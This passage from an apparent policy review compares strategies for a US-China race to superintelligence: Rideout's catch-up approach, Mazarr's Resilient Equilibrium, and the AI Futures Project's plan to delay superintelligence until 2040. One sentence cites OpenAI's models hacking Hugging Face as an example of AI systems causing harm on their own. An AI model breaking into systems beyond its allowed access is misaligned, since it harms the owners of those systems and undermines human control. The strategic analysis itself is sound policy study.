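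Under Rideout, if China were about to reach a strategic monopoly, the United States would try to catch up and prepare defences, relying on China needing time to turn a breakthrough into usable power. It would not bomb China's data centres or begin a crash programme. Frelinger and Mueller expect the United States to have time to respond because new technology spreads slowly through armies and economies, and because followers can often copy a leader.

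The blog's review calls the possibility of AI that rapidly improves itself the central weakness of this approach. If Chinese research were moving at ten times today's pace, an American defence that took a year to field would be behind by the equivalent of ten years of research at today's pace. The Lowy Institute argues that the winner of an AGI race could keep its monopoly almost indefinitely, so there would be no temporary lead for others to outlast. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* treats whether such a lead would last as an open dispute between those who expect rivals to erode it through investment and imitation and those who think AGI could let the leader make it permanent.

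New weapons take time to build, which gives Frelinger and Mueller's argument some support even in the fast case, but Rideout would help much less against an attack that needed only software.

### Restraint, assurance and resilience

Michael Mazarr, who worked on Rehman and colleagues' critique of MAIM, sets out a more diplomatic alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes and would try to use new AI capabilities with restraint. They could also cooperate against shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

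Mazarr doesn't expect promises to be enough, because the two governments trust each other too little. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI and keep investing so that it never fell decisively behind. Most importantly, it would make itself harder to harm by hiding, dispersing and defending parts of its AI industry, improving cybersecurity throughout society, and rehearsing how to run essential services when some systems fail.

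Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the lesson of the Cold War, because mutual assured destruction discouraged first strikes and MAIM makes them the normal way to enforce the rules. He wants both countries to be able to retaliate in many ways, so that neither could expect to get away with an attack made possible by superintelligence.

His case depends on superintelligence arriving in many small steps, at different times in different fields. Drug discoveries need testing and new machines need factories, so even very capable AI would take years to produce some advantages. He expects a series of separate dangers, such as cyberattacks and AI systems that cause harm on their own, before any country could dominate the world. One example is OpenAI's models hacking Hugging Face, which a threat to destroy Chinese data centres would not have prevented.

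Mazarr admits that the situation could change if "a single, profound threshold" forced one side to confront the possibility of strategic defeat. He thinks leaders will probably see that progress is gradual and uneven, and that an attack would be too impractical and risky to tempt them. If a crisis came anyway, he expects mutual commitments and resilience to cushion its effects.

This is reassuring about most crises but not about an actual strategic monopoly, which would defeat the retaliation that Mazarr relies on to deter the stronger side. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, warns that a large AI lead could make a disarming nuclear strike more feasible, which could start and end a war within hours. Protecting power stations and data centres would then matter less than protecting submarines and missile launchers.

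The promise not to attack would also be hardest to keep in that case. If it had an exception for an imminent monopoly, the two governments would have to agree on when the exception applied, and would again face MAIM's problem of drawing a line. Without an exception, each might doubt that the other would keep the promise if it thought its own survival was at stake.

Expectations about the pace of AI have also shifted away from Mazarr's view. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that some experts now think superintelligence could arrive as soon as next year, as AI speeds up research and could create a runaway loop. Mazarr could be wrong about the speed of AI research and still be right that military power would change more slowly. But leaders who saw research accelerating out of control might act before they knew whether he was right.

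### A delay with shared research

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* gives more weight to the possibility of a sudden jump and proposes preventing one by agreement. In its "Plan A", the world delays superintelligence until 2040, publishes all AI research, and lets dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Countries also deliberately enter "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each could destroy the others' computing power.

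Plan A keeps the mutual vulnerability of MAIM but removes most of the lead that a dominance strategy depends on. If a country tried to gain a monopoly, the others would know much of the same science and could destroy the computers it needed. The danger is a secret project, which could use everyone else's published research while keeping its own discoveries private. Plan A would therefore depend heavily on finding such projects before they got far ahead.
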